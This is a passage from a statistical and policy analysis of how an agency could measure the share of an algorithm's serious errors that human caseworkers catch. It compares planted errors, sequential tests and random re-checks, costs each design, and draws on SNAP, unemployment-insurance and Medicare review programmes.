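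The ICO treats mystery shopping as optional and does not specify how many exercises to run, how often, or what result would be acceptable. It doesn't ask for a capture rate either. It does expect, among other measures, a log of overrides with reasons and a documented test plan, which must give the sampling method and size, target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances. Those targets apply to the AI system's outputs, so an organisation could meet the expectations in full without learning how many of the system's errors its reviewers miss. The same plan could easily include a target for seeded cases.

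### When planted errors differ from real ones

The main objection to seeding is that planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Planting more errors makes the estimate more precise but does not correct any bias this difference causes.

Suppose half of the agency's 1,000 serious errors are easy (90% caught) and half are hard (30% caught), as in the capture–recapture example. If 80% of the seeds are easy, the study will report a capture rate of 78% instead of 60%, whether it uses 100 seeds or 10,000.

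Seeds drawn from past errors are realistic, but they may not have the right mix of easy and hard errors. Caseworkers have caught 450 of 500 easy errors and 150 of 500 hard ones, so a random selection would be 75% easy if drawn from the caught errors and 12.5% easy if drawn from the missed ones.

| Source of seeds | Share that are easy | Measured capture rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| All serious errors | 50% | 60% |
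| Errors that caseworkers caught | 75% | 75% |
| Errors that caseworkers missed | 12.5% | 37.5% |

An agency that takes its seeds from the override log will therefore flatter its caseworkers, and one that takes them from successful appeals will probably be too hard on them. The right mix would contain caught errors in proportion to the capture rate, which the agency doesn't know. But it can work out the capture rate by using both kinds of seed and recording the results separately. Let *a* be the capture rate on seeds that caseworkers originally caught and *b* the rate on seeds that they originally missed. If *C* is the capture rate for all serious errors, a share *C* of them are of the caught kind and the rest are of the missed kind, so

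*C* = *aC* + *b*(1 − *C*)

which gives

*C* = *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*)

In the example, this is 0.375 / 0.625, or 60%. With 100 seeds of each kind, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. The method assumes that the seeds are representative samples of caught and missed errors, and that the caseworkers who receive them are as good at catching errors as those who handled the originals. Caught errors are easy to sample from the overrides, but missed errors found through appeals are a biased sample because they include only those that claimants noticed and contested.

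Real missed errors are less expensive to find in the riskiest 5% of accepted decisions, where 1 in 175 cases contains one. Collecting 20 would take about 3,500 re-checks and cost $420,000, and they would still not represent the 30% of misses that look like low-risk cases. Evans and colleagues could find real misses more easily because missed cancers tend to be discovered later. Some of their planted cases were mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as normal, one or two years before another screening found the cancer.

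Where the agency can't obtain a representative set of errors, it should plant errors of varying difficulty and report the capture rate for each level. If caseworkers catch 90% of the easy planted errors and 30% of the hard ones, the overall rate for real errors must lie between 30% and 90%, provided that real errors fall within the same range of difficulty. Readers can then see how much the overall figure depends on the assumed mix of easy and hard errors.

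A seeding study will overstate the capture rate if it leaves out errors that reviewers can't detect from the file because including them seems unfair. Re-checks that rely on the file overstate the rate in the same way.

A small random sample of real decisions can reveal that the seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones. Suppose caseworkers catch 90% of the seeded errors and 600 real errors. If they also catch 90% of real errors, they have missed about 67, and a random sample of 10,000 accepted decisions should contain 0.7 missed errors on average. If they catch only 60% of real errors, the sample should contain about four. The agency could decide in advance to distrust the seeded figure if the sample contains three or more. It would then reject the 90% figure only about 3% of the time if that figure were correct, and about 77% of the time if the true rate were 60%.

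This check would cost $1.2 million, about 15 times as much as the 130 seeds. It would also miss smaller discrepancies. A capture rate of 70% implies 2.6 missed errors in the same sample, which is too close to four to distinguish with 10,000 re-checks.

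## Stopping early with sequential designs

In every plan so far, the agency fixes the sample size before it starts. For natural cases, that size depends on the prevalence of serious errors, which the agency has to guess. If it guesses 1 in 500 and wants 93 serious errors, enough for a margin of 10 percentage points, it will re-check 46,500 cases. If the true prevalence is 1 in 2,000, it will find only about 23 errors, and the margin will be about 20 points. If it instead guesses 1 in 2,000 and the true prevalence is 1 in 500, it will re-check 186,000 cases, find about 372 errors, and spend $22.3 million on a margin of 5 points. The 10-point margin it wanted would have cost $5.6 million.

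A sequential design avoids this guess. The agency examines results as they arrive and stops by a rule that it fixed in advance.

### Inverse sampling

In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling*, Haldane (1945) proposed inverse sampling, which means counting until a fixed number of rare items have turned up, instead of examining a fixed number of items. He used blood counts to illustrate the problem with a fixed sample size. If someone counts 1,000 corpuscles, one type might come out at 20%, give or take 1.3 points, which is more precise than many purposes require. A rarer type might come out at 1%, give or take 0.31 points, which is hardly distinguishable from an estimate of 2%.

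If sampling stops once *r* serious errors have been found, the relative precision depends only on *r*. When a share *p* of cases are serious errors, the wait for each one averages 1/*p* cases, with a standard deviation of nearly 1/*p*. The total wait for *r* errors averages *r*/*p*, and because the waits are independent, its standard deviation is about √*r*/*p*. Dividing this standard deviation by the average gives a relative error of about 1/√*r*, whatever *p* is. An appendix to the National Academies' *Data and Management Strategies for Recreational Fisheries with Annual Catch Limits* (2021) applies the method to rare fish. Its slightly more exact formula, √*r*/(*r* − 1), gives a relative standard error of 49% after finding six fish of a rare species, 24% after 20 and 10% after 100.

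The estimate of the prevalence is (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of cases examined. The simpler estimate, *r*/*n*, is too high on average because sampling always stops just after an error is found. The bias is severe when *r* is small. If the prevalence is 1 in 1,000 and sampling stops at the first error, *r*/*n* averages about 7 in 1,000.

To estimate the capture rate, the agency can re-check randomly chosen cases until it has found 93 serious errors, whether the caseworker caught or missed them. The margin of error is then about 10 percentage points at any prevalence. Stopping this way does not bias the capture rate, because caught and missed errors both count toward the 93. The cost, however, varies with the number of re-checks needed. At the agency's true prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the study would need 93,000 re-checks on average, but 95% of such studies would end between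 about 75,000 and 113,000, at a cost of $9.0 million to $13.5 million.

In the two-pool design, the agency would set a target for each pool, such as 207 caught errors among the overrides and 25 missed errors among the acceptances. These targets can waste a lot of money when caseworkers miss few errors. If they missed only 100 a year instead of 400, finding 25 would take about 245,000 re-checks and cost $29.4 million. The study would measure the 90% capture rate to within 4 points, far more precisely than the agency asked.

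Inverse sampling therefore needs a maximum sample size to limit spending. Chen (2008) points out in *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling* that the pure method has no upper limit on sample size, and that in practice people use a version that stops at the target number of errors or at a maximum sample size, whichever comes first. A study that reaches the maximum first is a fixed sample with fewer errors than the target.

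The 1/√*r* rule is also an approximation. By this rule, 16 finds are enough to estimate the share to within 50% of its true value with 95% confidence. *On Estimation of Finite Population Proportion* (2008) proves a bound that holds for any true share and requires 42 finds for the same precision and confidence. An agency that must defend its figure in court might want that guarantee, but finding 42 missed errors would take about 103,000 re-checks of acceptances.

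### Wald's test for 80% against 60%

An agency may only need to know whether its caseworkers are performing as promised, which often doesn't require knowing the capture rate to within 10 points. Suppose the director says they catch 80% of serious errors, and a critic says 60%. With the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, the agency keeps a running score of how strongly the results favour one figure over the other.

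Each error that turns up changes the score by the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of that result if the director is right divided by its probability if the critic is right.

a catch adds ln(0.80/0.60) = 0.288

a miss adds ln(0.20/0.40) = −0.693

A miss therefore cancels about 2.4 catches. The score starts at zero, and the agency stops when it passes one of two boundaries. If both risks of a wrong verdict are to be 5%, the boundaries are

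±ln(0.95/0.05) = ±2.944

At the upper boundary, the results so far are 19 times as probable under the director's figure as under the critic's, and at the lower boundary the reverse is true. At its shortest, the study ends in the director's favour after 11 catches in a row, or in the critic's after five misses in a row. After 12 catches and eight misses, the score is −2.09, which is between the boundaries, so the agency continues the study.

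The expected length of the study is the average final score divided by the average step. If the director is right, the study ends at the upper boundary 95% of the time and at the lower one 5% of the time, so the average final score is 0.9 × 2.944, or 2.65. The average step is 0.8 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693, or 0.0915. The expected length is therefore 29 errors. The same calculation with a true rate of 60% gives 25. A fixed-sample test with the same two risks needs 54. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same risks needs fewer observations on average when the true rate is one of these two figures.

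The next table also gives the average length for other capture rates. The costs assume $600 for each seeded case. For natural cases, they assume that finding each serious error takes 1,000 re-checks at $120 each.

| True capture rate | Errors needed, on average | Cost with seeded cases | Cost with natural cases |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 12 | $7,200 | $1.4 million |
| 80% | 29 | $17,400 | $3.5 million |
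| 71% | 43 | $25,800 | $5.2 million |
| 60% | 25 | $15,000 | $3.0 million |
| 40% | 10 | $6,000 | $1.2 million |
| Fixed test | 54 | $32,400 | $6.5 million |

The last step usually carries the score a little past the boundary. These averages don't account for that, so real studies would run a few errors longer.

The test ends soonest when caseworkers are clearly good or clearly bad. It takes longest at a capture rate of about 71%, where catches and misses balance and the score tends to move neither up nor down. The University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution* shows the same pattern for a test of whether 0.5% or 1% of items are defective, with risks of 5% and 10%. The average sample is 1,289 items if the share is 0.5% and 1,222 if it is 1%, but 1,863 for a share in between. A fixed test would need about 2,370, so the sequential test still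 needs fewer items on average. An individual study can run well past the fixed sample size, though, and at a capture rate of 71% the two verdicts are about equally likely.

With seeded cases, the agency should give each one to a different caseworker, because the test treats every result as independent. With natural cases, it has to draw a plain random sample. If it re-checked overrides at a higher rate than acceptances, its sample would contain too many catches, and the steps given above would be wrong.

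### Looking without a rule

A sequential design requires more than checking the results now and then. Suppose an analyst plants 50 seeds to test the director's claim that caseworkers catch 80% of errors, and the claim is true. The analyst will reject it if there are 16 or more misses, the lowest cutoff that keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting the claim below 5%. With this cutoff, that chance is 3.1%.

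Suppose the analyst also looks after 10, 20, 30 and 40 seeds and applies the same standard each time. That means stopping at five misses out of 10, eight out of 20, 11 out of 30 or 13 out of 40. The chance of wrongly rejecting the claim at some point rises to 8.8%, nearly three times as high, because each look is another chance to stop on an unlucky run of misses that later results could have offset.

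Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount how McPherson showed doctors that ten looks at accumulating trial data raise a 5% risk of a false positive to nearly 20%. He also gave the remedy in a table. If researchers plan ten looks and require a significance level of 1.07% at each, the overall risk returns to 5%.

### Planned looks and error spending

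Group-sequential designs develop this remedy. Researchers schedule a few looks at the data and divide the total permitted risk of a false verdict among them. A common version, the Pocock rule, uses the same strict threshold at every look. In a worked example in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a trial with three equally spaced looks has a total risk of 2.5%, of which the first look uses 1.10 percentage points, the second 0.79 and the third 0.60. The maximum sample is 1.151 times that of a trial with a single look at the end. Researchers who would have used 100 seeds with a single look would instead look after about 38, 77 and 115.

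The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires very strong evidence at the first look and less at later ones, so a study that runs to the end loses little statistical power. Both rules assume a fixed schedule of looks. In the 1980s Gordon Lan and David DeMets replaced the schedule with a spending function, which sets how much of the total false-positive risk researchers may have used by the time a given share of the planned data has been collected. Researchers can then move a look forward or back without exceeding that total.

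A few scheduled looks are easier for the agency to run than Wald's test because re-checkers work in batches and a manager can't reconsider a study after every case. ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017), an international standard for factory inspection, lists drawbacks of one-at-a-time plans, including rules that inspectors easily misunderstand, unpredictable workloads and long delays when each test takes a while. According to the standard, these plans are suitable only where inspecting an item costs a lot compared with the overheads. The agency probably meets that condition, since each re-check costs $120.

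### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence lets the agency check the results as often as it likes and stop for any reason, including a budget cut. It is a series of intervals, one for each check, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true rate. For an ordinary 95% interval, that probability applies only to a single check.

One way to construct such a sequence uses the same idea as Wald's boundaries. Take any candidate value *C* for the capture rate. Compare the probability of the results so far at that value with their average probability over all values from 0 to 1. If *C* is the true rate, the average starts out equal to the probability at *C* and has no systematic tendency to grow relative to it, so the chance that it ever becomes 20 times as large is at most 1 in 20. The agency can therefore keep every *C* for which this has not happened. With *x* catches among *n* errors,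 the interval contains every *C* for which

probability of exactly *x* catches in *n* > 1 / [20(*n* + 1)]

Suppose caseworkers catch 56 of 93 errors. An ordinary interval runs from about 50% to 70%, while this one, which stays valid at every look, runs from 44% to 75%. Narrowing its margin to 10 points would take about 270 errors instead of 93. Other constructions are narrower near a sample size chosen in advance, but any such interval has to be wider than one that is valid at a single look. Collecting 270 errors is affordable with seeds, at $162,000, but would cost $32.4 million with natural cases, at 1,000 re-checks per error.

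### Acceptance sampling

Factories have long used acceptance sampling to pass or reject batches of goods. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards institute NIST, the method was first used to test bullets during the Second World War, when firing every bullet would have left none to ship. The inspector draws a random sample from the batch, counts the defects and rejects the batch if there are more than a set number. The purpose is to decide whether the batch is acceptable, not to estimate its quality.

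The fixed test of 80% against 60% is a plan of this kind. The agency plants 54 errors, passes the office if caseworkers miss no more than 15, and otherwise fails it. Each kind of wrong verdict has a probability of about 5%. Wald's test is the sequential version. Double plans are intermediate, with the inspector drawing a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. For batches of very good quality, ISO puts the greatest possible saving at 37% for double plans and 85% for fully sequential ones.

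Klie and colleagues applied these plans to checking hand-labelled data. They calculated that acceptance sampling can cut the number of labels to check by up to 50%, compared with using a confidence interval to estimate the error rate. They also simulated the plans 1,000 times on two datasets with known errors. They used a strict standard, meant to accept a dataset with 1% wrong labels and reject one with 3%, and a relaxed standard, for which the figures are 2% and 5%. The table gives the average number of labels to check.

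| Dataset and standard | Wrong labels | Confidence interval | Fixed plan | Sequential plan | Sequential plan with a cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CoNLL 2003 (names in text), strict | 6.42% | 803 | 585 | 92 | 92 |
| IMDB (film reviews), strict | 2.01% | 992 | 682 | 627 | 462 |
| IMDB (film reviews), relaxed | 2.01% | 260 | 305 | 620 | 155 |

The first dataset is so far above the limit that the sequential plan rejects it after 92 labels. The second lies between the two figures of the strict standard, where the sequential plan without a cap barely improves on the fixed plan, and under the relaxed standard it needs twice as many labels. A cap on the sample size prevents studies from running this long, but it must be designed in from the start. ISO warns that adding a cap to a plan designed without one distorts the plan's error risks, and it forbids switching between types of plan once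 inspection has begun.

The agency should apply acceptance sampling to the capture rate, not to the share of errors among accepted decisions. Because errors are rare, that share would be tiny even if caseworkers caught none of them, and the office would pass any plan that tolerates 1% or 2%.

### Stopping rules in document screening

Researchers who summarise all the studies on a medical question may have to screen tens of thousands of abstracts. Software puts the abstracts most likely to be relevant first, and the screeners would like to stop once they have found, say, 95% of the relevant studies. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a rule by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen for stopping with a stated level of confidence that this target has been met. The rule uses the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of drawing each possible number of relevant abstracts from a finite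 set without putting any back.

Suppose screeners have found 190 relevant studies and have 8,000 abstracts left to read. If they have found less than 95% of the relevant studies, at least 11 must remain. They draw the remaining abstracts in random order. If 11 relevant studies were left, the chance of drawing about 1,900 abstracts without finding any of them would be 5%. So if they draw 1,900 irrelevant abstracts in a row, they can stop and leave about 6,100 unread. If they apply the test after every abstract instead of at planned points, the risk of stopping too soon rises somewhat above 5%, for the reason given earlier.

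The earlier audit of 42,900 acceptances, which certifies a capture rate of 90%, uses the same calculation and fails two-thirds of the offices whose true rate is 96%. A sequential version could fail fewer of them. The agency would re-check 52,500 acceptances and pass the office if it finds no misses. If it finds exactly one, it would continue to a total of 78,800 and pass the office if it finds no more. Each stage has at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing an office with 67 or more misses, so the total risk is at most 5%.

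An office with a capture rate of 96% would now pass about 43% of the time instead of 33%. But the audit would cost $6.3 million at the first stage and up to $9.5 million in total, compared with $5.1 million for the simple version. Sequential rules can't make rare misses cheap to find, because the minimum number of re-checks proved by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also applies to adaptive audits.

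### What to report after an early stop

A study that stops because the results look good tends to overstate the catch rate. If caseworkers catch 80% of serious errors, about one in 12 of Wald's tests will end after 11 catches in a row. The director would get the correct verdict, but it would be wrong to report that caseworkers catch 100% of serious errors. A study that stops after a run of misses tends to understate the catch rate.

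For drug trials, ICH's draft guideline *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) generally expects "limited to no bias in the primary estimate", as quoted in Bretz, Rantell and Koch's *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials*. The agency can respect that principle in two simple ways. It can publish the verdict with an interval from a confidence sequence, which for 11 catches out of 11 runs from 61% to 100%. Or it can plant the remaining seeds after the verdict and estimate the rate from all 54, which gives up the saving but yields an unbiased figure. For a public claim about a safeguard, the second option seems worth another $26,000.

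### When the algorithm or the reviewers change

An agency using a sequential design may be tempted to spread the study over several years, adding a few re-checks whenever it has money. If it spent $1.2 million a year on re-checks of random cases, it would find about ten serious errors annually. Collecting 93 would take more than nine years, and even with Wald's test the study would take two and a half to three.

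In that time, the agency will probably have updated its algorithm and replaced many of its caseworkers. If the capture rate were 75% in the first half of the study and 45% in the second, the pooled estimate would be about 60%, which describes neither period. With 47 errors from each half, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points, so the study would probably detect only a large change.

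Wald's test can go wrong because its score carries old results forward. Suppose caseworkers catch the first eight errors, which brings the score to 2.30. The agency then installs a new version of the algorithm, whose errors are harder to spot, and the capture rate falls to 60%. The test will still accept 80% as the capture rate about half the time. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, the British edition of the standard, assumes that defects occur randomly and independently, and gives a process under statistical control as an example of where to use its plans. A benefits office's process is not under statistical control during a software change.

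The agency should therefore record the algorithm's version with every result, and start a new study when the version changes or when it retrains its caseworkers. This is hardly feasible with natural cases, because the old study will rarely have finished. It is easy with seeds, because 29 seeds at two a week take about 15 weeks, which may well fit between software releases.

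## What a study costs and why few institutions run one

An agency that replaces its algorithm every year or two will have to measure the capture rate more than once, so the cost of a study recurs. The costs given so far are mostly for re-checks, at 2 hours each and $60 an hour, and leave out several other items in a full budget.

### The parts of a budget

Take the design that samples by risk band, with 37,800 re-checks. The table adds illustrative amounts for the rest of the work.

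| Item | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Re-checks | 37,800 cases at 2 hours | 75,600 | $4,536,000 |
| Second re-checks | 395 apparent errors and as many sound cases | 1,580 | $94,800 |
| Case retrieval | 10 minutes a case | 6,300 | $378,000 |
| Specialists | 1 hour at $150 for one case in 20 | 1,890 | $283,500 |
| Design, management and analysis | A statistician for half a year at $100 an hour and a manager for a year at $60 | 2,550 | $187,000 |
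| Total | | 87,920 | $5,479,300 |

The additions raise the cost by about 21%. To retrieve a case, a clerk has to fetch the file, recover the algorithm's original output, and hide what the caseworker did with it. If the case system overwrites the original output, the agency cannot recover it and must change its software and wait for new cases. Specialists might be doctors for disability claims or lawyers for questions of immigration status.

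Design and analysis take up a far larger share of a small budget than of a large one. Planting 130 errors, at ten hours each, costs $78,000, and 400 hours of a statistician's time would add $40,000.

The study may also displace ordinary reviews. If an ordinary review takes ten minutes, the year's million reviews take about 167,000 hours, or 98 staff-years of 1,700 hours. If the agency takes re-checkers from ordinary reviews and doesn't replace them, the 75,600 hours of re-checks displace about 454,000 reviews, in which caseworkers would have caught about 272 serious errors. The study would find only about 51 serious errors that caseworkers had missed. If the agency hires replacements, the $60 an hour pays for them and no reviews are lost. A budget should therefore count either the wages or the lost reviews, but not both.

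### What each design buys

The next table compares the main designs on the cost of handling cases alone.

| Design | Cases | Hours | Staff-years | Cost | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Plain random sample | 93,000 | 186,000 | 109 | $11.2 million | Capture rate within 10 points |
| Two-pool design | 67,300 | 134,600 | 79 | $8.1 million | Capture rate within 10 points |
| Sampling by risk band | 37,800 | 75,600 | 44 | $4.5 million | Capture rate within 10 points |
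| 130 seeded cases and 10,000 random acceptances | 10,130 | 21,300 | 13 | $1.3 million | Catch rate for planted errors, with a rough check against real ones |
| 130 seeded cases | 130 | 1,300 | 0.8 | $78,000 | Catch rate for planted errors within 10 points |
| Wald's test with seeded cases | 29 on average | 290 | 0.2 | $17,400 | A verdict between 80% and 60% |

The plain random sample would take more staff time than all the reviews it evaluates, but it assumes only that the re-checks are right and that the agency has guessed the prevalence correctly. The two-pool design also needs a log that reliably separates overrides from acceptances. Sampling by risk band achieves its margin of error only if the risk score puts 70% of the misses in the riskiest 5% of acceptances. The seeded designs are cheap because they assume that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If the agency could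 prepare and handle each seed in eight hours instead of ten, 130 seeds would cost about $62,000. The average length given for Wald's test assumes that caseworkers actually catch 80% of the errors.

### Public programmes that re-check random cases

Several American programmes already pay for random re-checks on this scale. One covers the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. Every month, states randomly sample households that receive benefits. State reviewers read each file again, interview the household and collect new evidence about its circumstances.

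In the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) expects 46,418 such reviews a year. It estimates that a state spends 8.4 hours on each: 3 reading the case record, 3.5 on a field investigation, 0.5 on the interview, 0.9 identifying discrepancies and 0.5 analysing the errors. The total is about 390,000 hours a year, or 229 staff-years of 1,700 hours. At the invented agency's rate of $60 an hour, each review would cost $504 and the whole programme $23.4 million a year. According to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, federal staff then review about half of the cases again, which adds to the cost.

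The Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program* (2024) describes a similar system for unemployment insurance. States investigate about 47,000 claims a year, an average of 457 paid and 450 denied claims per state. A paid claim takes 10.2 hours and a denied one about 6.7, and the overall average is again 8.4. At the Department's figure of $58.13 an hour, the investigations cost $488 each and $23.0 million a year. Claimants, employers and others spend another 222,000 hours answering questions, time the Department values at $9.5 million.

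Judging by these figures, 2 hours is probably optimistic for a re-check that looks for evidence outside the file. At 8.4 hours, the invented agency would pay $46.9 million for the plain random sample, $33.9 million for the two-pool design and $19.1 million for sampling by risk band. The cost of seeded cases would rise by far fewer dollars. If two people each spent 8.4 hours confirming every seed, 130 seeds would cost about $178,000.

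Expensive re-checks can still miss a lot. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that the tax authority adjusts its research audit results to account for what examiners failed to detect. The adjustment raises its estimate of underreported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, which implies that examiners found only about half of the total.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) gives an independent medical review contractor a stratified random sample of about 37,500 claims a year from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. The contractor judges whether Medicare should have paid them. According to CGS Medicare's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) Program*, CMS permanently reduced the sample from 50,000 claims, starting with reporting year 2025. Cutting a sample by a quarter widens the margin of error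 by about 15% if nothing else about the design changes.

For fiscal year 2027, CMS requests $77.7 million for measuring error rates and plans to use another $30.0 million in mandatory funds. This money covers private Medicare plans, Medicaid, children's health insurance and insurance exchanges as well as Medicare claims, so the cost per Medicare claim cannot be calculated from the published budget.

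Unemployment insurance samples have shrunk too, at least in some states. The Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet* says that before 1997 states investigated between 400 and 1,800 paid claims a year. The department now sets the number at 360 in the ten smallest states and 480 in the others. The programme began investigating denied claims as well in 2001.

These programmes measure errors that remain in final decisions, and none reports a capture rate. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* puts Medicare's improper payment rate at 6.55% for fiscal year 2025, or $28.83 billion, including payments for which a provider failed to send adequate records. Like the residual error rate among accepted decisions, this rate doesn't show how well reviewers catch errors.

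SNAP's payment error rate, the dollars that states overpay or underpay as a percentage of all benefits, has the same limitation. It also doesn't measure application denials, according to *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026) from APHSA, an association of state human services agencies. A state could wrongly refuse thousands of applicants without changing its error rate. The unemployment programme does sample denials, but it too examines only the final decision.

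Where an algorithm makes the first decision, the agency could make such samples more useful with a small change: preserving that decision and having reviewers judge it along with the final one. Reviewers could then count the errors that caseworkers corrected and those they left in place, and estimate the capture rate from the random sample. The average SNAP sample has 876 cases per state. If one first decision in ten were wrong, the sample would contain about 88 errors, enough to estimate the capture rate with a margin of roughly 10 percentage points. But it would usually contain at most one serious error if such errors occurred in one first decision in a thousand.

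### The SNAP simulation

The lack of measured capture rates matters when governments decide how to organise review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses SNAP quality-control records to compare ways of choosing cases for preauthorization review, in which an experienced colleague checks a caseworker's decision before the state pays.

One strategy uses a statistical model to rank cases by their risk of a payment error. Reviewers start with the riskiest case and check chosen parts of it, such as earned income or housing costs. Another strategy has a language model read every file and flag specific discrepancies. A combined strategy has reviewers check all the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search unflagged cases in order of risk.

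Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on records from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and ran the simulation on those from 2024. The simulation created flags from the errors in the records, omitting some at random and adding false ones, without using an actual language model. It excluded errors that would leave no trace in a file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

| Assumption | Ordinary check of one category | Check of one AI flag |
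|---|---:|---:|
| Review time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance that a reviewer corrects an error that is there | 50% | 80% |
| Cost at $40 an hour | $6.67 | $3.33 |

Twenty-six states and the District of Columbia started with a payment error rate of at least 6%, the level at which states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The combined strategy brought 26 of these 27 jurisdictions below 6%, risk scores alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as the combined strategy at the median, among jurisdictions where both succeeded.

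The assumptions help explain why the difference is so large. In the simulation, 80% of flags mark real errors and reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% of flag checks lead to a correction, at $5.21 per correction. In an ordinary check, there is often nothing to correct. If one in five checked categories contained an error, only 10% of ordinary checks would lead to a correction, and each correction would cost $67.

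Chohlas-Wood assumed the 50% and 80% capture rates, which apply to particular kinds of review. If reviewers corrected 80% of errors in ordinary checks instead of 50%, the sevenfold difference would shrink to 2.8-fold. At 90%, it would be 2.5-fold. Changing the length of an ordinary check has an even larger effect. The difference would be 3.5-fold if a check took 5 minutes and 14-fold if it took 20.

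The main assumption about time seems to favor AI. The simulation allows 20 minutes for checking earned and unearned income, but Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced caseworkers checked both in under 5 minutes. If the ratio kept falling in proportion to review time, it would be below two at that state's speed, although such quick checks might also correct fewer errors. The comparison also leaves out the cost of building the AI system and connecting it to state computers.

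A state could measure both rates instead of assuming them. Under the formula, a margin of 10 points would require 97 planted errors for ordinary checks and 62 for flag checks. At the invented agency's cost of $600 per planted error, the total would be about $95,000.

The simulation's risk model also provides a rough test of the invented agency's budget. In the median jurisdiction, a case with an error had a 77% chance of scoring higher than a case without one. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the riskiest 5% of cases would contain about 27% of the errors, not the 70% assumed for the invented agency. To reach 70%, a case with an error would need about a 94% chance of scoring higher. With only 27% of the misses in its riskiest band, the agency would need about 61,000 re-checks, costing $7.4 million, not much less than the $8.1 million for a two-pool design that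 uses no score. Serious errors may be easier or harder to predict than SNAP payment errors, but an agency should test its score before it budgets only $4.5 million.

### Why few institutions measure the capture rate

The SNAP, unemployment and Medicare programmes together re-check about 131,000 cases a year, so cost alone does not stop institutions from running large studies. These reviews exist because federal law requires them, and the rules for completing them are strict. USDA requires a corrective action plan from any state that completes less than 98% of its required reviews, and the Department of Labor generally waives its deadlines only after catastrophes.

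Rules on human oversight seldom require organisations to measure how often reviewers catch errors, and the EU's AI Act doesn't. For the UK, Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's local councils, says that human review must be "timely, meaningful, and competent" and more than a token gesture. An organisation can try to show this with training records and written procedures. The American programmes suggest, by contrast, that a legal duty to measure makes institutions more likely to do so, though the money at stake in those programmes may be one reason the duty exists.

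Staff shortages probably matter as well. Good re-checkers are experienced caseworkers, and agencies rarely have any to spare. Chohlas-Wood notes that states lack the staff to double-check every detail of every case before payment. Even compulsory programmes are sometimes interrupted. According to its *2025 Medicaid & CHIP Supplemental Improper Payment Data*, CMS stopped asking states and providers for data from April to August 2020 because of the pandemic. After the 2025 government shutdown, APHSA asked USDA to drop all October and November cases from the SNAP sample and reduce its size. The same pressures plausibly discourage agencies from starting a capture-rate study that nobody requires, but this is conjecture.

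Random re-checks are also unrewarding. In the invented agency's low-risk band, one acceptance in 7,758 contains a missed error, so a re-checker who spent 2 hours on each case would find one about every nine years. A manager could easily decide to assign that person to other work. Many states already use predictive models to direct SNAP reviews towards risky cases, which is sensible if the aim is to correct errors. The idea that the low yield of random re-checks has led managers to reject capture-rate studies is again conjecture.

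Measurement can also be expensive for the institution being measured. USDA says that under a 2025 law, most states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their benefit costs, starting as early as October 2027. For a state that issues $1 billion in benefits, crossing the threshold would cost at least $50 million a year. The National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* reports that states sample an average of about 1,000 cases a year and question whether so few can represent their caseloads. If the payment error rate were a simple share of cases, a sample of 1,000 would measure a rate of 6% to within about 1.5 percentage points, so chance could put a state on either side of the threshold. States also benefit from finding few errors in their own cases, which makes USDA's second reviews more important.

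A capture rate could create legal trouble in another way. As Shoosmiths explains, the UK's data-protection regulator can fine organisations that break the law, and people who suffer damage can claim compensation. If an agency found that its caseworkers caught only 20% of serious errors, claimants could use the finding to argue that its human review was not meaningful. A high rate, however, would be better evidence for the agency than a list of training courses. Institutions may avoid measuring the rate because they fear the result, but this is conjecture and hard to test, since an institution with that motive has little reason to record it.

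### When a study pays for itself

Suppose the $4.5 million study leads the agency to change how caseworkers review decisions, and the capture rate rises from 60% to 70%. Caseworkers then catch 100 more serious errors a year. If the improvement lasts only one year, the study pays for itself if preventing each error is worth more than about $45,000.

For many errors, that is more than the harm avoided. A household wrongly refused $500 a month for a year loses $6,000 in benefits. At that value, the study would have to prevent 756 errors to recover its cost, but caseworkers miss only 400 a year. If a wrong refusal leads to eviction and months in emergency housing, the harm could well exceed $45,000. Most of that harm would fall on the household or on other public services, so a study that benefits society could still look like a loss in the agency's accounts.

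A fuller calculation has to allow for the cost of the improvement, how long it lasts, and the chance that the agency acts on the results at all. Let *S* be the cost of the study, *F* the cost of the improvement, *q* the chance that the study leads to it, *a* the additional catches per year and *t* the number of years it lasts. The study pays if the value of preventing one error is greater than

(*S* + *qF*) / (*q* × *a* × *t*)

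If a $4.5 million study has a 50% chance of leading to a $1 million improvement, and that improvement lets reviewers catch 100 more errors a year for three years, the study breaks even when each additional catch is worth about $33,600. If the study uses 130 seeded cases instead, the break-even value is about $3,900 per catch, most of which pays for the improvement.

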